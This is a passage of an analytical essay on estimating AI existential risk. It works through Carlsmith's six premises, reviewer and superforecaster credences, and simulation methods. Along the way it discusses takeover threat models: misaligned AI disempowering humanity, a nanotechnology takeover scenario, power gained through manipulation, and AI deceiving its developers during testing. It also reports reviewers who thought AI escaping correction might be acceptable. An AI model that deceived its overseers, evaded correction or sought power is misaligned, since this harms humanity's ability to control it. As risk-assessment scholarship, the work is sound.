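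Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first does, and so on. The table shows what several imaginary forecasters would conclude. Each entry, except those in the last column, is the chance that a story succeeds if the stories to its left have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
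|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by only a factor of nine on each story. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to their chances of survival, which are 34% and 99.99%. It also gives a 24 to 81% probability of destruction for someone who rates each story between 5 and 25%, but the lower figure should be 32%.

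Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures because they think each story faces serious obstacles. A ban, for instance, would need worldwide agreement even though every country would gain by breaking it. They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance to get below 5%. The calculation doesn't show that such confidence is unreasonable.

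Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen and colleagues never substantiated the claim that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. States, for example, have conflicting goals and seek power, but they don't usually destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that peace between states depends partly on deterrence, and humanity might be unable to deter a much stronger AI. They also say they never claimed alignment was extremely unlikely to succeed. A reader who agrees with Svarc can raise the chance in the alignment column, and the probability of destruction falls in proportion to the chance that alignment fails. If the moderate optimist raises it from 50% to 80%, his probability of destruction falls from 6.25% to 2.5%.

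Their method also changes who has to defend an assumption. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that people usually assume humanity will survive and look for ways it might not. The method here is to assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and look for ways it might be saved. Although this starting point is no more neutral than the usual one, it means a sceptic can no longer just call each story of disaster speculative, because the stories of survival are speculative too.

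Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, explains how the survival-story method of Cappelen and colleagues complements Carlsmith's. Both methods multiply probabilities. Carlsmith's premises are together enough for catastrophe, but catastrophe could also happen in ways he overlooked, so his product is a lower bound. Catastrophe requires every survival story to fail, including any that Cappelen and colleagues overlooked, so their product is an upper bound.

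Dung's example of an overlooked survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some misaligned and outside human control, that keep each other from taking over. Dung doesn't think a catch-all category for other survival stories would solve the problem, because nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of scenarios she hasn't imagined. He recommends using both methods. If someone's lower bound is above her upper bound, at least one of her estimates must be wrong.

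Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound and are happy to add Dung's example as a fifth story, but they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might not, such as illness or a better party. He could stay away for an unlisted reason, but this is unlikely. This comparison favours them too much, because people know from long experience why guests miss parties but have no such experience with extremely powerful AI. How much an extra story matters depends on its chance of success. For the moderate optimist, a fifth story with a 10% chance would lower the risk from 6.25% to 5.6%, and one with a 50% chance would halve it.

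The published figures can't simply serve as the two ends of a range, either. Carlsmith's 5% covers the period up to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. They also don't count AI gaining political control as destruction if people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, whereas Carlsmith would probably count such control as disempowerment if it was permanent. Anyone using Dung's check has to estimate both bounds themselves, for the same outcome and period.

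Even though the stories are ordered, we still need to consider how they are connected. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should give doom a higher probability than the model first suggests, because of how the layers of protection are related. For instance, the moderate optimist's 50% for oversight has to be his credence that oversight would work in a world that has already failed to limit AI or align it. If he hasn't imagined that world, he has made the insurer's mistake, and his 6.25% is too low.

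### Allowing for a flawed argument

A forecaster can add an allowance for each omitted route she thinks of, but her whole argument might also be unsound. Ord and colleagues showed that this possibility can add more risk than she calculated. Suppose she puts the risk of a disaster at one in five million, but there is a 1% chance that her reasoning is flawed and a 1% risk of disaster if it is. The chance of flawed reasoning alone contributes a risk of one in 10,000, so the total is at least 500 times her estimate.

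The chance of a flaw isn't negligible even in careful physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began operating, physicists calculated that the risk of it producing a kind of matter that would consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk.

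Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. The case treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit. A safety argument can therefore be quite likely to contain a flaw without this adding much danger. The overall risk depends as much on the risk if the argument is flawed as on the chance of a flaw, and Ord and colleagues admit that the former is the hardest figure to estimate.

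The adjustment is largest for extreme estimates. Suppose the strong optimist, who gives destruction a probability of one in 10,000, admits a 5% chance that his reasoning is badly flawed, and puts the risk of destruction at 5% if it is. His estimate rises about 26-fold, to 0.26%. The same kind of doubt lowers the estimate of someone as pessimistic as Soares, whose remaining hope of survival includes the chance that his whole model is wrong.

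Allowing for a flaw in the argument would barely change Carlsmith's 5% estimate. If there is a 20% chance that his argument is badly flawed, and the risk in that case is between 1% and 10%, the total is between 4.3% and 6.1%. His estimate varied more than that with his mood. A forecaster who has already added two percentage points for routes the premises miss should not count those routes again in the risk she assigns to the flawed case.

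A second argument can reduce the danger from a flaw in the first if it relies on different assumptions. In a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any tiny black holes it produced would quickly evaporate. In case that was wrong, they also argued that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Carlsmith's three-premise version protects much less against such flaws, because it relies on the same reasoning about APS systems and alignment as the six-premise version.

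## Which premise moves the total most

Someone who accepts the form of Carlsmith's argument but rejects his 5% estimate has to change at least one of his six credences. Halving any one of them halves the product, and the same rule holds for any other proportional change. But credences can't exceed 100%, so a reader can double one of 40% but not one of 95%, which means the premises with lower credences have more room to raise the total.

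### The sensitivity of a product

Let T be the product of all the credences and p the credence in one premise, so that the other credences multiply to T/p. If a forecaster became certain of the premise, her total would rise to T/p, which is 1/p times the old total, and if she became certain that the premise was false, it would fall to zero. Each percentage point added to her credence in the premise adds T/p of a percentage point to the total. The table applies this to the credences in Carlsmith's report.

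| Premise | Credence | Total if the premise were certain | Fall in the total if the credence drops by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 7.9% | 0.8 points |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 6.4% | 0.6 points |
| 3. Alignment is difficult | 40% | 12.8% | 1.3 points |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 7.9% | 0.8 points |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% | 1.3 points |
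| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 0.5 points |

Carlsmith's credences in the premises about alignment and disempowerment have the most room to rise, but certainty about either would raise the total only to 12.8%, and certainty about both would raise it to 32%. A very high total requires high credences in all six premises, while a single very low credence is enough to make the total very low. For example, someone who agreed with Carlsmith about everything except disempowerment, and gave that 0.5%, would get a total of 0.06%.

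The total can fall to zero only because the product leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a probability of a if some condition holds and a lower probability of b if it doesn't. Her total is then

(a × p) + (b × (1 − p)),

which can't fall below b. Each percentage point on p adds only a − b of a percentage point.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked experts for a and b directly. The condition was that AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, to the point of matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The outcome was an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive. The median expert gave this outcome a 10% chance if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If those were the only two possibilities,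 moving ten percentage points of credence from slow to rapid progress would add 0.8 points to the total. Someone who ruled out rapid progress would still have a total of 2%.

These calculations hold the other credences fixed, but real evidence seldom bears on only one premise. A reader who learns that AI systems often deceive their developers during testing should raise her credence in premise 3, and probably in premise 4 as well, since a system that can fool its developers may also hide its plans from its users. If she changed only one credence, she would underestimate how much her total should rise.

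Carlsmith also tried changing all six credences together. His low-end figures gave a total of about 1% and his high-end figures about 40%. He didn't list the figures, but they needn't have been extreme. Six equal credences of 46% multiply to about 1%, six of 61% to about 5%, and six of 86% to about 40%. An error of 25 points in the same direction on every premise would therefore turn 40% into 5%. Carlsmith added that readers might find the variation towards higher risk especially worrying.

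### Splitting a disagreement with logarithms

When two people have rated the same premises, the ratio between their totals equals the ratios for the separate premises multiplied together. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. If A and B are the two totals, and a₁ to a₆ and b₁ to b₆ are the credences behind them, then

log(A/B) = log(a₁/b₁) + log(a₂/b₂) + … + log(a₆/b₆).

Dividing each term on the right by log(A/B) gives the share of the disagreement that comes from that premise.

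Ben Garfinkel, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave credences that multiply to 0.4%. Carlsmith's total is 12.7 times as high.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Ratio | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 30% | 2.17 | 30% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 1 | 0% |
| 3. Alignment is difficult | 40% | 15% | 2.67 | 39% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 50% | 1.30 | 10% |
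| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 11% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 1.27 | 9% |

Nearly 70% of the disagreement between Garfinkel and Carlsmith comes from premises 1 and 3. Garfinkel expected APS systems to take longer to arrive than Carlsmith did. In his review for Open Philanthropy, he called the discussion of instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the argument, and he thought developers might find it easy to select for systems that don't seek power. The two would learn little from debating incentives, because their credences in that premise are equal.

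Logarithms are useful here because the effect of changing a credence, measured in percentage points, depends on which other credences have already been changed. If Garfinkel first raised his 15% for premise 3 to Carlsmith's 40%, his total would rise by 0.7 points. If he made the same change last, after adopting all of Carlsmith's other credences, it would rise by 3.2 points. In both cases, the change multiplies his total by 2.67.

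The method gives a difference between 0.0001% and 0.001% the same weight as one between 1% and 10%, although the second matters far more to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention. It also fails if anyone answers 0%, because zero has no logarithm.

### The published reviews

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and others to review Carlsmith's draft and rate its premises. Twelve agreed to publish their reviews. The table lists the nine who gave a figure for every premise, with Carlsmith for comparison.

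| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
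| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The philosopher David Wallace gave no figure for premise 6. He put the total at 2%, even though he gave premise 1 only 10%. An anonymous computer scientist skipped premise 3 and put the total below 0.001%. Soares rated the three-premise version and put the total above 77%, about 3.5 million times Thorstad's estimate.

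Thorstad's total is low mostly because of his credences in premises 3 and 5. Carlsmith's credence is 400 times as high for premise 3 and 80 times as high for premise 5, and these two differences make up 84% of their disagreement on a log scale. Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith about premises 1 and 6. If he adopted Carlsmith's credences for premises 3 and 5 and kept the rest of his own, his total would rise from 0.00002% to 0.7%.

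In his review, Thorstad asked for a better positive argument for instrumental convergence. His later paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to mathematical results that are supposed to supply one. Soares co-wrote one of the two models that the paper examines in detail, so the reviewers with the highest and lowest totals disagree about the same piece of mathematics. Doubting these theorems is a good reason for a low credence in premise 3, but a much weaker reason for a credence of 0.1%. Even if the theorems fail to prove that AI systems will seek power, that doesn't show that they won't, and training could produce the behaviour in some other way.

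The reviewers with high totals got them from moderately higher credences in several premises. Lifland's total is almost six times Carlsmith's, but none of his credences is more than twice Carlsmith's. He gave the same figures as Carlsmith for premises 1 and 6 and higher ones for the other four. A critic would have to persuade Lifland on several premises to bring his total down to 5%, whereas persuading Thorstad on either of two premises would raise Thorstad's total at least 80-fold.

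The reviewers differ most on premise 3 if Thorstad is included, with the highest credence 800 times the lowest. Without him, the highest is only about five times the lowest, and the widest range is on premise 4, where the software engineer gave 10% and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave 90%. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so these ranges don't measure how much experts in general disagree.

### Two totals above the product

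Kokotajlo's credences multiply to 44%, although he put the total at 65%. Certainty about any single premise wouldn't close this gap. Even if he raised his 75% for premise 3 to 100%, the product would be only 58%.

Routes outside the six premises would explain the whole gap only if Kokotajlo thought catastrophe had about a 38% chance even if at least one premise was false. Carlsmith's allowance implies 1 or 2%. Kokotajlo also worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, so he may have thought his six answers were slightly too low. Six credences of 87% multiply to about 43%, and six of 93% to 65%. An average error of six points would therefore explain the gap, and he might not notice an error that small on any one premise.

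In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave 85% to APS systems becoming feasible by 2070, 95% to alignment being difficult, and 95% to misaligned systems then causing an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 77%. He also thought this total was a bit low, because he had probably not corrected properly for the multiple-stage fallacy and because catastrophe might happen even if not all three premises were true.

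The first premise accounts for 15 points of Soares's remaining 23%. He described this hope as having "more time than I expect", and said he would give much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070. But timing explains little of his disagreement with Carlsmith, who gave the same three premises 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares's credences are higher by factors of 1.3, 2.7 and 4.8, so on a logarithmic scale more than half of the disagreement is about the third premise, which covers what happens after someone deploys a misaligned system.

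Soares expects that such a system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else quite suddenly. He imagines an AI designing tiny machines that spread into every human bloodstream before killing everyone at once. He thinks the main obstacle to building these machines is the quality of thought required, and that an AI 90% of the way to a working design would not have 90% of the power. Carlsmith replied that technologies often improve gradually. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took years to develop ones that could cross the Atlantic. He also found it harder to tell a convincing story of takeover without advanced nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking ability.

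Carlsmith suggested that Soares re-estimate the risk while varying these assumptions, for instance by supposing that AI progress is slower or a decisive advantage is harder to get. This would be more informative than arguing about the 95% as a whole. If Soares's figure stayed high under slow progress and no nanotechnology, their disagreement would have to come from something else, such as how well institutions respond to warnings.

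### The Good Judgment study

Superforecasters also rated the six premises in Carlsmith's report. The philanthropic FTX Future Fund started the review project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took it over after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy contracted with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for $231,000 to have superforecasters review the report.

Twenty-one superforecasters took part at first. Good Judgment classed ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts, and collected their reviews in September 2022. They worked alone and answered nearly the same survey as the other reviewers. In an added question, which described the multiple-stage fallacy, they had to say whether the product of their credences differed from the probability they would have given directly to a catastrophe in which all six premises were true.

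Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where the superforecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers. Other superforecasters joined in. After a last round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

| | Carlsmith | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 | Carlsmith's figure divided by the May 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
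| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 0.8 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3. Alignment is difficult | 40% | 50% | 58% | 0.7 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 2.6 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 8 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 25 |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | 5 |

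The May 2023 superforecasters' credences in the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. But their credences in the last three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with 25% for his. Combining their first three credences with his last three would give a total of about 10%, twice his own.

The disempowerment premise accounts for a factor of 8 in the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters', more than any other premise. The superforecasters' figures imply about a 10% chance that misaligned AI causes a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, but only about a 0.5% chance that it disempowers humanity. Someone trying to decide which estimate is closer to the truth would therefore learn most by studying how a disaster of that size could grow, and what governments and companies would do to stop it.

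The superforecasters also answered four questions that didn't use Carlsmith's premises. Their median probabilities for the arrival of AGI were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming that AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, which leaves out the risk from AGI that arrives after 2070. The 2.4% is more than twice their 1% for Carlsmith's argument, but it covers another 130 years and includes catastrophes that don't satisfy his six premises.

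### Why the medians don't multiply to the total

The May 2023 medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the median stated total. In September 2022 the product was larger than the stated total, at 0.9% compared with 0.3%. Between the two dates, the product fell by about three quarters while the stated total tripled.

The median total can differ from the product of the median premises even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose three people rate an argument with two premises. Anna gives them 40% and 90%, Ben gives them 90% and 40%, and Clara gives them 40% and 40%. Their totals are 36%, 36% and 16%, so the median total is 36%. But the median for each premise is 40%, and the product of those medians is 16%. If Clara gives both premises 90% instead, the median total is still 36%, but the product of the medians is 81%.

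The median for each premise may come from a different person, so the product of the medians may not be anybody's estimate. Taking the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers) of the forecasters' credences in each premise would avoid the problem. If every forecaster multiplies correctly, the product of these means is exactly the geometric mean of the totals. But a single answer of 0% makes the result zero, and one of the AI experts in the first round gave disempowerment 0%.

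Some superforecasters also stated totals that didn't match their own credences. One AI expert's credences multiply to about 0.4%, but the expert stated a total of 15%. Another's multiply to 0.007%, but that expert stated a total of 5%. These two are more likely to have forgotten to suppose the earlier premises true than to have thought that nearly all the risk lay outside Carlsmith's premises. The second expert gave 5% to disempowerment, 6% to existential catastrophe and 5% to the whole argument, which makes more sense if none of the three figures is conditional on the earlier premises.

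The stated 1% is a better guide than 0.2% to the group's view of the whole argument, because it is the median of the totals people gave. Using 1% also makes the gap with Carlsmith fivefold rather than 25-fold. The factor of 8 for disempowerment is part of the 25-fold gap, so agreement on that premise would not necessarily raise the superforecasters' stated total to 8%.

### Vague wording

People may also give different credences because they understand the premises differently. Open Philanthropy told reviewers that it wanted only a loose sense of their views, given as rough probabilities of imprecisely defined claims. Soares replaced APS systems with his own broader concept, roughly AI that can think long and deeply enough to do something very dangerous, and said that this might explain some of his apparent disagreement with Carlsmith. The choice of concept can make a large difference. The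 superforecasters gave 80% to APS systems becoming feasible by 2070 but only 40% to AGI existing by then.

*A model based approach to AI existential risk* presents a computer model based on Carlsmith's premises and describes a workshop where research fellows discussed them. The fellows took premise 3 to mean that at least one APS system somewhere would be misaligned. But other developers might have aligned systems by then and could use them for defence. A reader who imagines such defenders will give premises 4 and 5 lower credences than one who imagines that every APS system is misaligned, even though both suppose that premise 3 is true.

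The fellows also found that a trillion dollars of damage fit poorly as an intermediate stage in some kinds of takeover, because an AI that gained power through manipulation and economic pressure might not cause any obvious damage until it was in control. They were unsure whether spending on defence should count towards the trillion.

Garfinkel raised a similar problem in his Open Philanthropy review, where he noted that a single neural network and a large collection of specialised programs could both count as an APS system. He said he would be more optimistic if power-seeking arose only from interactions among many programs, because measures such as keeping humans involved in decisions would then be more promising. Carlsmith agreed. Two reviewers could therefore differ about premise 5 because they had different kinds of system in mind.

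According to *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, experts asked for the same probability about AI risk can give answers as far apart as 15% and 80%. Two meteorologists would rarely differ that much about rain. With the other premises unchanged, a difference of that size on one premise changes the total more than fivefold.

Sometimes a misunderstanding affects the separate credences much more than the total. Aschenbrenner gave 65% to high-impact failures and 20% to disempowerment if they occur, while the anonymous software engineer gave 10% and 90%. Aschenbrenner's figures multiply to 13% and the engineer's to 9%, so they nearly agree about how likely misaligned systems are to disempower humanity if the first three premises are true, even though their figures for each premise are far apart. The engineer may have expected people to correct small failures easily, so that only a very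 capable system could cause a trillion dollars of damage.

Combining neighbouring premises therefore helps check whether a disagreement comes from where one premise ends and the next begins. Carlsmith's credences in premises 4 and 5 multiply to 26%, and the superforecasters' May 2023 medians multiply to 1.25%. Carlsmith and the superforecasters would therefore still differ by a factor of about 21 if everyone ignored the trillion-dollar threshold between the two premises.

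### The moral question in premise 6

The last premise is partly a moral question. Two people who expect the same AI systems to take control and do the same things may still disagree about whether the result is a catastrophe. Carlsmith notes that someone might be optimistic because she expects the systems to be conscious, to enjoy their existence, or to share some human values. The definition makes this harder to settle, because Ord intended "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agent that humans create. A flourishing civilisation of AI systems might therefore fulfil humanity's potential even if humans had no power in it.

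Some reviewers took this possibility seriously. Aschenbrenner gave premise 6 only 50%, partly because he thought the values of systems that escaped correction might be better than human values. Tarsney gave it 80% and thought that humans might have been wrong not to hand over power voluntarily.

The superforecasters' first-round answers fell into two groups. Nine of the 21 gave premise 6 at least 95%, eight gave it 20% or less, and only four were in between. Few answers were therefore near the median of 76.5%, and a few changed minds or new participants could move it a long way, as happened by May 2023. The AI experts' median was 20%, while the non-experts' was 95%. Some of the forecasters with the lowest answers seem not to have assumed, as they were meant to, that disempowerment had already happened. Otherwise, someone who answered 0.1% would have to be nearly certain that humanity's permanent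 loss of control would not be a catastrophe.

One reason Carlsmith gave for not deferring to the superforecasters on premise 6 is that it involves a moral judgment. But premise 6 explains only part of their disagreement. Without it, his credences multiply to 5.4% and their May 2023 medians to 0.5%, which is still about a tenfold gap. Among the nine reviewers who rated every premise, the highest credence in premise 6 is only about twice the lowest. Thorstad and Kokotajlo both gave it 98%, so it doesn't explain the gap between their totals.

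Large disagreements also remain when people have time to discuss what a question means. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 experts and forecasters with opposing views worked together. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, about 167 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. For a broader bad outcome over the next 1,000 years, the two groups gave 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things would go wrong and how badly. Carlsmith's six premises all have a deadline of 2070, so a reviewer who expects the same events to take a century longer will give a low total without rejecting the reasoning behind any premise.

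## Uncertainty about the credences themselves

A forecaster who gives a premise 40% may feel that 20% or 60% would have been almost as reasonable. She can record this by giving a range and saying how likely she thinks each value in it is. Carlsmith took a simpler approach and set all six credences low, then all six high. This gave him two extreme estimates of the overall risk but didn't show how likely the values in between were.

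Using a range for a single premise makes no difference to the credence someone should have in it. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a 60% chance that it lands heads 45% of the time. By the law of total probability, her credence in heads on the next toss should be (0.4 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.45), or 55%. It is less obvious whether ranges make a difference when credences in several premises are multiplied. One essay used ranges to cut an estimate of AI risk from 18.7% to 1.6%.

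### Monte Carlo simulation

The usual way to multiply ranges is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats the calculation many times with different inputs.

1. It draws a value for each premise at random, so that likelier values come up more often.
2. It multiplies these values to get one total.
3. It records the total and starts again with new draws, usually several thousand times.
4. It sorts the totals, and the forecaster reads off their average, their median and the share that fall below any figure she cares about.

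Suppose an argument has three premises, and the right credence for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other two. There are then eight equally likely combinations.

| Premises at 90% | Number of combinations | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The average of the eight totals is 12.5%, but seven of them are below 10%.

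Anyone who has to bet should use 12.5%, even if the right figure for the risk is probably below 10%. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 unrelated ventures of this kind and pays £1,000 for each one whose three premises all turn out true. The insurer should expect to pay on 125 of them, so it has to charge £125 per policy to break even. Given the right figures for each venture, seven policies in eight would be worth less than £100, but the insurer can't tell which ones.

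The average total here is also what she would get by multiplying the average for each premise, 50% × 50% × 50%. If X and Y are the uncertain values for two premises, then

average of XY = (average of X × average of Y) + covariance of X and Y.

The covariance is zero if X and Y are independent, positive if they tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. So if X and Y are drawn independently, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, however wide their ranges are. The same holds for more than two independent variables.

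Positive correlation raises the average. If a single hidden fact is equally likely to put all three premises at 90% or all three at 10%, the product is either 72.9% or 0.1%, and the average is 36.5%. This kind of dependence misled the insurer with the chemical plants. Someone who gives a single credence for each premise, conditional on the earlier ones being true, has already allowed for it.

### The Fermi paradox

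For some questions, the width of the ranges does matter. The physicist Enrico Fermi wondered why, in a galaxy with so many stars, humans have seen no sign of another civilisation. Researchers often use the Drake equation to estimate how many civilisations there should be. It multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets where life begins, and how long a civilisation remains detectable. Researchers almost always use a single number for each factor.

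Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that multiplying point estimates of uncertain factors creates the paradox. In their simplest example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around a star, and each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting all nine to the midpoint of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is less than one in 10⁴³. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, 21.45% of the simulated galaxies were empty. The average is still 100 civilisations per galaxy because the factors are independent, but the most crowded galaxies account for much of that average.

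Sandberg and colleagues collected dozens of published estimates for the Drake equation and split them into their factors. They drew one published figure for each factor at random, multiplied them to get a "synthetic point estimate", and repeated this many times. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but 30% of the estimates were below one civilisation. When they instead used their own ranges for the scientific uncertainty, that share rose to 52%, even though the mean was still 27 million. They concluded that finding no other civilisations in the galaxy shouldn't be surprising.

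### The 1.6% estimate of AI risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), which the health economist Alex Bates posted under the name Froolow, applied the same method to Carlsmith's premises. The FTX Future Fund was offering prizes for essays that changed its views on AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI was invented, and had said that an estimate of 3% would lead to a major change in its plans.

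Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. He used Carlsmith's questions with a few changes. He asked respondents to assume that AGI would be invented, removed the 2070 deadline, and added a question to separate AI that escapes control from AI that someone deliberately orders to do harm. Multiplying the average answers to each question gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. When asked for this probability directly, respondents gave an average answer of 23.2%.

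Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying together one randomly chosen answer to each of the six questions, so a single product could combine the views of six people. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Bates summarised them as 1.6% and concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. Bates turned each total into odds, took the geometric mean, and turned the result back into a probability. A few very low totals can pull such an average down a long way. After a reader asked about outliers, Bates removed extreme answers, including the lowest tenth on each question, and the headline figure rose to about 7%.

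Bates also checked whether the method itself was producing the low figures. Varying Carlsmith's own credences by no more than 1% left his total almost unchanged. Merging the six premises into four made very low totals rarer but hardly changed the geometric mean. These checks show that the low totals come from wide disagreement in the survey answers, but not that 1.6% is the right way to summarise those answers.

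The essay later won a third prize of $25,000 in a contest that Open Philanthropy held after the Future Fund closed. Schukraft wrote in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries, and had rewarded some entries for arguing clearly even though the judges rejected their conclusions.

### Arithmetic and geometric averages

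Several readers objected that 1.6% can't be anyone's credence in catastrophe if the simulated totals represent worlds we might be living in. In Bates's results, 7.6% of the totals were above 35%. Even if the risk in every other world were zero, the overall probability would be at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%. The arithmetic mean of the totals was 9.65%, and by the law of total probability, someone who accepted the simulation should use that figure.

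In the case with three premises, the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the insurer used this to set her price, she would charge £32 for each policy and lose an average of £93 on each one.

The contrast between 18.7% and 1.6% also exaggerates the importance of the ranges. Bates calculated the 18.7% from the geometric mean of the odds for each question, which gives a lot of weight to answers such as 99.9%. Multiplying the arithmetic means instead, as a reader suggested, gave 9.74%. This is almost the same as the simulation's average of 9.65%, as expected when the draws are independent, so the uncertainty itself had almost no effect on the average. Switching to the arithmetic mean for each question therefore removes about half of the original 18.7%, and the rest of the fall to 1.6% comes from using the geometric mean for the totals.

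Bates accepted that the arithmetic mean is better for examples with coins, but thought the geometric mean of odds was a reasonable default for combining people's forecasts. This view has some support. The survey of methods in *opinion pooling* covers both linear pooling, which averages probabilities, and multiplicative pooling, which includes geometric averages. If one expert gives an event 1% and another gives it 10%, the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2% and the arithmetic mean is 5.5%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean in this case. Supporters of the geometric mean point out that if the first expert lowered her estimate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean would hardly change.

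But Bates has to treat the totals as opinions to justify the 1.6%, and as possible worlds to claim that we probably live in a low-risk one. If they are opinions, there is a case for the geometric mean, but the share of them below 3% is only how often a mixture of people's answers comes out low. If they are possible worlds, that share could be the probability of living in a low-risk one, but then the arithmetic mean gives the probability of catastrophe.

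Drawing survey answers separately for each premise mixes different people's answers, so most of the resulting totals are nobody's opinion. Suppose one respondent gives 99% to each of six premises and another gives 10% to each. Their own totals are 94% and one in a million, which average 47%. Drawing the answers separately lowers the average to 2.6%.

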